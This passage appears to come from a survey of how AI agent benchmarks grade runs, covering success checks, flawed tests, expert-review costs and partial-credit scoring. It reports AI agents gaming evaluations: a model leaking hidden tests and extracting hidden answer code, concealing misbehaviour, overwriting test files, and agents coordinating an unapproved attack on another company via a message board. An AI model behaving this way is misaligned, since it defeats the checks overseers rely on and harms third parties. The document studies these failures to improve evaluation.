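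| SciCode | Writing a unit test and passing it | 50% | 27% |
| CORE-Bench | Producing the required output files before writing the final report | 30% | 27% |

Half of the SciCode runs in which the agent wrote a test and passed it still counted as failures, even under a lenient standard that counted solving any one part of a task as success. No model solved more than 10% of the complete tasks, so nearly all of this testing earned no credit under the usual score. On CORE-Bench, 70% of the runs that included a check were failures.

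Recovering from an error was also associated with success. CORE-Bench runs in which the agent failed to find a file and then found it with a different search succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% of other runs. Neither comparison shows that checking or recovering caused the success. An agent on an easy task gets further, so it has more results to check. The researchers say that testing for causation would require correcting an error where it occurred and replaying the rest of the run, which they couldn't afford to do.

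At least one tool call went wrong in every successful SciCode run and in 84% of successful CORE-Bench runs. A developer who saw only that these runs passed would not know how much the agents relied on recovering from errors.

Some failures had little to do with the agent. On AssistantBench, 56% of failed runs ended when the browser or the software around the model appeared to crash, compared with 2% of successful runs. Agents hit a missing package or another obstacle they couldn't get past in 44% of failed runs on SciCode and 40% on CORE-Bench.

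### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator treats misconduct can change a headline result more than tenfold. METR (2026) found this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on its suite of software tasks.

METR reports an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, then fits a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the time horizon does not measure how long the agent can run. An agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 10 hours, and it may finish them in minutes.

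METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

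| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If horizons double every four months, a 24-fold difference is about a year and a half of progress.

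Each treatment rests on a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. METR's standard method, in effect a gate with a single condition, counts cheating attempts as failures and so assumes that the model would have failed those tasks honestly. The resulting figure is too low if the model sometimes takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting the attempts as successes assumes that the model would have solved the tasks anyway. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for locating the 50% point, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

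METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures would make the success rate about a fifth higher.

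Task scores leave out other conduct entirely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents being tested in July coordinated an attack on another company through a message board that nobody had approved.

### Whether a win by an unforeseen route is still a win

Someone who cares only about results could object that an agent that reaches the goal by an unexpected route has still reached it. On this view, marking the agent down for its conduct has the same drawback as grading it against a fixed sequence of steps.

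One of GPT-5's airline runs supports the objection. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a cheap ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance. The agent correctly refused all three. It then found her a new flight for $186, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking, and the run passed. Had the booking gone through, the database would no longer have matched the stored one, and the run would have scored 0. The person who wrote the task had not thought of a new booking. (Cao and colleagues still count the run as corrupt, because earlier on the agent had tried to transfer the customer to a human after she refused.)

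The shop runs the test to learn how an agent will handle real customers, so the steps an agent takes matter when they affect that prediction. Suppose the shop tests two agents on 100 eligible customers. One checks eligibility and the other doesn't, and both score 100%. After launch, 10 in every 100 customers turn out to be ineligible. The agent that checks still handles every case correctly, as its test score predicted, but the other pays out 10 refunds that it shouldn't, so its score overstated how well it would perform.

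The objection holds when the route is permitted, would work just as well outside the test, and does no harm that the check doesn't detect. A SWE-bench patch that fixes the bug in a way the developers never considered meets all three conditions, and the new flight would too. The objection also holds when people want the output itself. If an agent finds a mathematical proof and a program verifies it, the proof is valid no matter how many dead ends the agent hit first.

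The reply holds when the agent's success depends on something that won't be there later. The answers to real customers' questions aren't stored on Hugging Face, and a shop's conversations won't always end before the agent breaks a promise. The reply also holds when the harm falls outside the end state, as it did for the traveller who expected a 5 p.m. flight. That run was bad even under the original test conditions.

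An evaluator who isn't sure which case applies can often change the feature the route relies on and run the task again. For example, the shop can test its agent with an ineligible customer. METR could close the leak that exposed the hidden tests and see whether GPT-5.6 Sol still solves the task, although the model might find another leak. This works only for shortcuts the evaluator has noticed, which requires looking at more than the score.

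Test scores can fail to predict how well agents do in real work even when the agents pass without cheating. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with mechanical pass-or-fail scoring favour clear-cut tasks, and so overstate how well agents do in messy real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. METR's update of November 2026 added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of those designs useful. This evidence concerns agents' abilities rather than their behaviour, but it weakens the assumption that agents that pass a test will do equally well outside it.

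It may also be useful to predict the misconduct itself. METR concluded from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. A company about to give an agent access to its systems would want to know that, but could not learn it from any of the three time horizons.

Models differ widely in how often they take illegitimate shortcuts, which training on success alone can reinforce. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The rates may differ on other tasks or with other instructions. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, and METR also believes that the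 wording of a task affects how often models cheat.

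## Why success checks need experts, and how they go wrong

The shop could catch run B by having its success check require the agent to look up whether the customer is eligible before issuing the refund. The code takes a minute to write, but somebody has to know that this condition matters, decide what counts as looking it up, and make sure the new rule doesn't fail agents that establish eligibility in some other way. The AutoLibra complaint mentions experts because of this kind of work.

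### From a task to a check

Whoever writes a check must first decide what counts as done. The shop's policy or managers can settle whether a refund can be in store credit and whether the customer needs written confirmation. For a research task, there may be no answer until somebody chooses one. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. A paper doesn't state which of its results a reproduction must match or how much each one counts, so the researchers decided this with one of each paper's authors. They note that other rubrics (lists of grading criteria) would have been equally valid.

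The writer of a success check must then list the acceptable end states, which requires knowing what other competent solutions look like. One τ-bench task left out an acceptable end state because its writer didn't foresee a new $186 booking.

Turning the list into a program is mostly ordinary programming, but choosing what to measure takes expertise in the subject. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system that generates checks for agent tasks, describes several scientific checks with gaps that a specialist would notice. One grades a search for genes whose activity differs between samples, but doesn't penalize an agent for naming wrong genes along with the right ones. Another grades a program that prices financial options, but doesn't test the exercise boundary, the price at which the holder should cash in an option early.

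The writer should then try to fool the check by submitting nothing, every possible answer, or a correct solution with a piece missing. Software can do much of this. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens SWE-bench's tests by writing new ones for code that a patch affects but the existing tests never run. It also generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. The new tests still have to accept correct patches that differ from the developers' own, and telling these from wrong patches takes knowledge of the codebase.

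Finally, other people review the check. They need about as much knowledge as the writer, because they are looking for valid solutions that the writer overlooked.

### The cost in people and hours

PaperBench and two other OpenAI projects give an idea of the labour involved. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that software developers screened for unfair problems (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals turned their own work into tasks, such as producing a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

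| Project | Who did the work | What they produced | Reported effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93 Python developers | Quality ratings for 1,699 problems, of which 500 went into the benchmark | Three developers per problem, or about 5,100 reviews |
| PaperBench | Two research engineers and one of the paper's authors for each rubric | 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria for 20 papers | "Many tens of hours" per paper, spread over several weeks |
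| GDPval | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Five reviews per task on average, or about 6,600 in all |

Recruiting the right people was also hard. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to get 20 who would help, and they struggled to train anyone else to write rubrics of the same quality. OpenAI's o1 model summarised the papers well but couldn't produce a reliable rubric from start to finish. That was in early 2025, and newer models may do better.

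GDPval's main measure relies on experts to rank unlabelled pieces of work, so nobody has to write a success check, but every test of a model needs expert labour. For the 220 tasks in its public set, each model produced three answers per task and three experts graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average. If the experts graded each one separately, testing a single model took about a year of full-time work.

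Some checks take much less expert effort to create. GAIA's questions need little specialist knowledge, and the original SWE-bench reused tests that developers had already written for their own projects. But those developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every possible fix, which caused problems when the tests became a benchmark.

### Too strict or too loose

A check can go wrong by rejecting a valid solution or by accepting a bad one. The SWE-bench problem scikit-learn-14520 is an example of the first error. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that one of its functions ignored a setting called "copy". The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a discussion after the report. There are several sensible ways to fix the problem, but an agent would almost certainly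 fail the test because it sees only the user's report.

The 93 developers rated SWE-bench problems, and 61.1% of the problems received at least one serious flag for tests that might reject valid solutions, while 38.3% received one for a vague description. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems, probably including some sound ones, because a serious flag from any one of a problem's three reviewers was enough to remove it. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the 500 problems OpenAI kept. The score rose partly because the new set had a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty.

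Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025), in *OpenApps*, compare three ways of checking an agent that operates apps such as a calendar or a shop. Requiring the agent to repeat a human demonstration is too strict, because many sequences of clicks reach the same goal. Checking for one particular change is too loose. An agent could buy the right flight and also send the user's credit card details to a third party, and the check would find the flight and pass it. OpenApps therefore compares the complete state of the apps, s_t, with a target state:

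r = 1 if s_t = s_target, and 0 otherwise

For the refund task, a check only for the refund would pass an agent that also refunded a second order by mistake, but a comparison of the whole database would fail that agent.

Comparing the whole state does not fully remove either error. It is too strict if the writer stores only one target when several would be acceptable, such as two reasonable titles for the same calendar event. It is still too loose for run B, and it passes an agent that never starts the task if the correct outcome is to change nothing.

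The two errors can cancel out in an average. Let p be the share of runs that really succeed, α the share of good runs that the check rejects, and β the share of bad runs that it accepts. The reported success rate is

s = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

If p is 50% and both error rates are 10%, s is also 50%, even though the check misgrades one run in ten. These errors still make agents harder to compare. If the error rates are the same for both agents, the measured gap between them shrinks to 1 − α − β, or 80%, of its true size. Distinguishing an agent with a 50% success rate from one with a 55% success rate then takes about 2,440 runs per agent instead of 1,560.

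By this formula, strict checks mainly lower the scores of the best agents, because s approaches 1 − α as p approaches 100%. Loose checks mainly raise the scores of the worst agents, because s approaches β as p approaches 0.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known faults into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. (Zhu here is Yuxuan Zhu, who did not write AutoLibra.) It covers three things:

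- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark sets out to measure. Among other things, the agent must not have access to the answers, the environment must stay the same over time, and somebody should show that the task has a solution.
- Outcome validity: the check passes a run if and only if the agent did the task. For comparisons of end states, the stored answer should include every state that a successful run could reach. The comparison should also cover what the agent ought to have left alone, and the target should be hard to reach by a trivial change.
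- Reporting: the benchmark's creators publish its weaknesses, estimate their effect on scores and include simple baselines, such as an agent that does nothing.

Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The researchers measured what some of the faults could do to a score. (CVE-Bench, the last in the table, was not one of the ten.)

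| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| τ-bench, airline | Doing nothing passes every task in which the right outcome is no change | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
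| WebArena (websites) | Answers pass despite irrelevant additions, and empty replies can pass | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | The check looks for a command in a log, not for evidence that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

The do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that prints the entire airline database passes another 2% of the tasks, because the checks for those tasks only look for certain text anywhere in the reply.

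The table's figures measure three different things. Those for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score by exploiting the fault, and an agent that isn't trying to exploit it may gain little or nothing. The OSWorld figure is how many points a real agent lost, and the KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that an AI system had produced. Even a small error can change a ranking. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems without a correct patch, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

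Newer benchmarks also have loose checks. *Veritas* found that 57 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, failed to separate good runs from bad ones. In 24 of them, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. In the other 33, an agent that did nothing failed, but a nearly correct run passed. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the correct patch after one block of its changes was removed.

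Other researchers have rechecked failures to look for the opposite error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the failures it audited on five benchmarks should not have counted as failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the audited failures, the agent had done the task but the check missed it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Because the audit covered only failures, it can't show whether overall scores on these benchmarks are too low. τ-bench has both kinds of error. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors in its airline tasks also lowered scores.

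### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

By early 2026, the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tests. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

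At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three bugs and their tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

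The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 problems. Tests that reject valid solutions make problems harder to pass, so selecting problems that o3 often failed also selected the ones with strict tests. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full set of 500 is flawed, but the share could be much lower than 59.4%. The selection was also a poor way to find loose tests, because they make problems easier to pass.

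Three reviewers had checked all these problems in 2024, and OpenAI had discarded any with a serious flag. Some of the remaining flaws also rewarded memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

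OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 (27.4% of the 731) were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

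This rate does describe the whole public set, although it leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. Faults can raise scores as well as lower them. The reviewers found strict tests and vague or misleading descriptions, but also tests that let incomplete work pass. Engineers chose this last problem as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review chose it in 4.1%. The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most about 70%, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones.

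OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but it published specific examples that others can inspect, and the finding about GPT-5.2 counts against OpenAI's own scores.

### What maintainers want but don't write down

Even sound tests in SWE-bench can leave out much of what makes a patch acceptable. Maintainers decide whether an open-source project takes a patch. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR asked some maintainers to review agents' patches. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase, and merging it into main makes it part of the official version.

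Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They said whether they would merge it and, if not, why not.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

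Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The objections went beyond minor details. Even when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents' scores fell by about half. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

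Maintainers expect short code that follows the project's conventions, even though bug reports rarely ask for it. New contributors learn this when a maintainer sends their work back, but the agents in the study had only one attempt and no such feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. More recent models may also do better. Still, the study shows that a test can't replace a maintainer's judgment, because the test doesn't check everything a maintainer looks for.

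Writing down everything experts look for would be difficult, partly because they disagree. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the patches that their own projects had already merged. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time about which piece of work was better. Although experts grade the work in GDPval, it leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully state.

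METR's maintainers found little sign of tests that were too strict. They looked at agents' patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which selected problems that o3 often failed. METR's sample was small, not random, and limited to three projects.

### Would better checks be enough?

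Someone could reply that all these faults are fixable, so we should write better checks rather than give up on scoring outcomes. There is good evidence that the faults are fixable. Zhu, Jin and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which removed an overestimate of 33 points. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, treat it like any other software. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how AI agents gathered evidence of faults in version 2.0 and proposed repairs. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and released the accepted repairs as version 2.1.

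Review works best on faults that someone can find by reading the task or trying an obvious trick. A reviewer can notice that the tests require a name that isn't in the task description. Running an agent that does nothing reveals tasks that pass without any work, and regularly rerunning a known solution shows when a website has changed.

Other faults appear only when an agent does something the reviewer didn't think of. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a check that looks reasonable but rejects a correct answer if an agent submits it in a different order. Similar faults occur in formal verification, where a program must come with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. *Vero* (2026) reports that these specifications can contradict themselves or require something impossible. Expert reviewers can miss these errors, which then appear only when an agent attempts the proof.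 Improving checks therefore depends partly on reading what agents did, and a check that worked for last year's agents may fail with more capable ones.

More tests also can't cover every way an agent can go wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all the developers' tests. Of those that were certainly wrong, 36.4% were wrong because the agent had made an extra, faulty change. The developers could write tests for their own change, but not for every other change an agent might make. Kirgis and colleagues make the same argument about exploits, since agents have already tampered with scoring code in ways that benchmark designers did not foresee.

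Once somebody has seen a behaviour, they can usually write a check for it. After reading run B, for example, the shop can require an eligibility lookup. But that check would also fail an agent that correctly worked out the customer's eligibility from the purchase date in the order record. To fix this, the shop would have to list every acceptable way to establish eligibility, and the next agent may use one that isn't on the list.

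The shop could use a general rule instead, such as "never issue a refund without good reason to believe the customer is eligible". This rule covers cases that nobody has listed, but a person or a model has to read the run and judge whether the agent followed it. Because AutoLibra works from comments on finished runs, nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour.

Good behaviour is just as hard to list in advance. PaperBench has hundreds of criteria for a typical paper, far more than most checks have. But an agent that found a mistake in the paper it was reproducing would get no credit for this unless the rubric's writers had included a criterion for it.

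## Partial credit for progress within a run

PaperBench gives an agent credit for each part of a paper that it reproduces, so an agent that gets halfway scores more than one that never starts. Other benchmarks now divide their tasks similarly, and *AgentTime* (2026) lists the scoring rules of several. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent earns weighted credit for each checkpoint it meets, and a run counts as a success only if the agent meets them all. Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench also return scores between 0 and 1. AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps, still returns only a pass or a fail.

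### Who chooses the parts and how a program detects them

Researchers call the parts of a task subgoals, checkpoints or stages, which mean nearly the same thing. An early example is *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 1,013 problems. One problem, set in a simulated house, is to put a clean egg in the microwave. Its four subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. The simulator describes the result of each action in words, and a program looks for the phrases that show a subgoal has been reached.

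Ma and colleagues wrote the subgoals by hand. For some tasks, a graduate student played through each problem and recorded the observations that a solution had to produce. Two other annotators then checked small samples and found errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures and 10% of the sampled household tasks. The team corrected these errors and any similar ones. They had considered using language models to write the subgoals, but in 2024 the models couldn't do it accurately.

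Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built 175 tasks for *TheAgentCompany*, set in a simulated software company where a language model plays the agent's coworkers. They described each checkpoint in English, then wrote a program to check whether the agent had reached it. In one task, the agent has to get a server running, and the programs check that it has downloaded the code, built the software and started the server. Where a checkpoint calls for judgement, a language model grades the agent's work against written criteria.

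A model judge can do more of the detection. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), each subgoal is a short grading note, and a model decides which notes the agent has satisfied. This reduces the need to write special software for each dataset. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) also builds the checklist automatically. Each item quotes the task text it is based on, so the checklist can't include unwritten requirements.

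Which steps can earn credit also depends on the evidence the program reads. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) designs its checkpoints to be judged from the final state of the simulated company's services alone. That wouldn't work for the first four steps of the refund task, because they leave the database unchanged. To credit those steps, the shop's program has to read the record of the agent's tool calls, as some of TheAgentCompany's programs do.

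### The progress rate and the checkpoint score

Ma and colleagues define an agent's progress rate after t steps as

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

K is the number of subgoals and s_i is the state after step i. The function f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if that state matches subgoal g_k, and 0 otherwise. The progress rate never falls because the formula takes the maximum. When GPT-4 opened the fridge in the egg task, its progress rate rose from 0 to 0.25.

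Some tasks have a target that a program can compare directly with the current state. In a spreadsheet task, for example, f is the share of cells that match the correct spreadsheet, and the progress rate is the highest share so far.

TheAgentCompany's score adds a bonus for finishing:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. On a task with four one-point checkpoints, each of the first three the agent passes adds 0.125 to the score, and the last adds 0.625. Xu and colleagues wanted to reward progress while keeping a strong incentive to complete the task.

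The best agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 26% of the points on the tasks it failed. The eight agents that used commercial models ranked in the same order on both measures.

Here are the four refund runs again, with one point for each of the six steps.

| Run | What the agent does | Share of steps | Score with the bonus |
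| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All six steps | 1 | 1 |
| B | Every step except the eligibility check | 5/6 | 5/12 |
| C | The first four steps, all correctly, then stops | 4/6 | 4/12 |
| D | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit separates C from D, which neither the database comparison nor the gate for rule-breaking could do. But B still scores higher than C, even though B broke the policy and C broke no rule. With equal weights, skipping the eligibility check lowers the score no more than forgetting to reply does.

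The shop could give the eligibility check more weight. For C to beat B, the check has to be worth more than the refund and the reply together, since C lacks both. If the check is worth three points and the other steps one each, C gets 6/8 and B gets 5/8, so C earns three quarters of the credit although the customer has no refund. It would be simpler to keep the equal weights and report separately whether the agent broke a rule.

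### Differences between agents that rarely succeed

Ma and colleagues introduced the progress rate partly because many models almost never finished their tasks. Llama2-13b had a success rate of 2.1% and a progress rate of 18.9%, and Mistral-7b had a success rate of 3.9% and a progress rate of 24.6%. The two measures also ranked some models differently. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than CodeLlama-13b but a lower success rate, partly because it often did the work in tool-using tasks and then failed to issue the "finish" command. A developer could probably fix a missing command more easily than a failure to do the work.

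To test the automatic progress rate, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight kinds of task, without seeing the rate. Their average ratings correlated above 0.95 with the progress rate on every kind of task. People who hadn't worked on the benchmark might agree less with the progress rate.

More recent evidence comes from Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Agent*. They had seven agents control a simulated robot arm on 30 tasks, with three attempts at each. Twenty of the tasks are fairly short, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Diao and colleagues score these by stable success, the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed. The other ten are longer and have between two and eight stages. Their measure for these is stable stage completion:

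SC_stable = average over tasks of (fewest stages completed in any attempt) / (stages in the task)

An agent that completes 3, 3 and 1 of a task's 4 stages in three runs therefore gets 1/4. This measure is strict in the same way as pass^k. One measure in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* is closer to pass@k. It credits the agent with its best progress in k attempts, so the same agent would get 3/4.

The table shows both stable measures, along with plain averages over all attempts, calculated from the results for each task.

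| Agent | Stable success, 20 short tasks | Average success, 20 short tasks | Stable stage completion, 10 long tasks | Average stage completion, 10 long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 92% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 73% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 63% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 20% | 52% | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15% | 43% | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 33% | 0% | 11% |
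| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% | 13% |

Astra leads on every measure, but the order below it changes. Opus 5 ranks second on success and sixth on average stage completion, while Sol moves from fifth to second. The two measures cover different tasks, and an agent may be good at short tasks and bad at long ones, so these changes don't show that the measures would rank agents differently on the same work. Some of the gaps are also tiny. Opus 5 and DeepSeek, with 30 attempts each, differ by about half a point on average stage completion.

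The comparison is fairer on the ten long tasks alone. Astra completed every stage in all three attempts on two of them, and no other agent did so on any, so stable success would be 0% for the other six. Measured by stage completion, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sol made some repeatable progress, Qwen made less, and Kimi and DeepSeek made none.

Scoring agents by their worst attempt can also hide differences between them. In one long task, the agent has to lift a hammer, touch a nail with it and drive the nail into a block. The published figures imply that Fable 5.1 completed all three stages in two attempts and one stage in the other, while Opus 5 completed one stage every time. Both agents therefore score 1/3 on the task.

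### Two valid routes to the same refund

Suppose the shop stores run A as the correct way to handle a refund: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, run the eligibility tool, issue the refund, and reply. A new run, E, is equally valid but follows different steps. The agent verifies the customer, then reads the policy before looking up the order. It works out in its reasoning that the customer bought the item 12 days ago and that the policy allows refunds within 30 days, so it issues the refund and replies without running the eligibility tool.

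The shop could score these runs by exact path matching, which compares each step with the stored step in the same position. It could instead use unordered subgoals, which give credit for stored steps taken in any order, or state-based milestones, which give credit for reaching a condition by any means. For the refund, it might choose four milestones: the shop knows who the customer is, the agent has both the order and the policy, the database contains the correct refund, and the customer has a reply.

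| Run | Exact path matching | Unordered subgoals | State-based milestones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, the stored route | 6/6 | 6/6 | 4/4 |
| E, a second valid route | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| B, no eligibility check | 3/6 | 5/6 | 4/4 |
| C, stops after four steps | 4/6 | 4/6 | 2/4 |

Exact path matching puts E below a run that never issued the refund. Scoring by unordered subgoals ignores the change of order but still penalizes the missing tool call, so E scores the same as B. State-based milestones give both E and B full marks. The tool calls in B and E differ only in the order of two lookups. Unlike the agent in B, the agent in E worked out that the customer was eligible, but someone has to read its reasoning to see that. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) scores agents by weighted checks on tool calls, end states, files and replies, and by design excludes the model's hidden reasoning.

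Ma and colleagues removed alternative routes from their tasks. An agent in their simulated science school could vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace, so they rewrote the task to specify the stove. They made such changes to 36 of the 90 science problems but to less than 5% of the whole benchmark. Agents can still take detours between subgoals. But even after these changes, a list of subgoals can include unnecessary steps. The five subgoals for freezing orange juice include opening the freezer and opening the fridge, so an agent that used only the freezer would lose a fifth of the credit.

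The wealth-management benchmark has a different remedy, called "make-good" credit. If the final spreadsheet is correct, the agent also gets credit for reading the input files, even if the program found no sign that it read them. This rule would correct run E's score, but it would also give run B credit for an eligibility check that the agent never made.

### Undone steps, weights and easy subgoals

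An agent can reach a subgoal and then undo it. AgentBoard's progress rate doesn't fall when this happens because it keeps the highest value so far, which is sometimes the right choice. Suppose the goal is to stack block A on B and B on C, and A is already on B. The agent has to lift A off before it can move B, so a score based on the current state would fall even though the move was correct.

But an agent that issues a refund and then cancels it should lose the credit. In Diao and colleagues' two kitchen tasks, a goal counts only if it still holds at the end. This rule probably matters most for their strongest agent, Astra. On the hard long tasks, 53% of Astra's failures at stages it had reached involved one stage disturbing, blocking or undoing another. The figure was 0% for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, whose failures mostly came from the physical operation itself.

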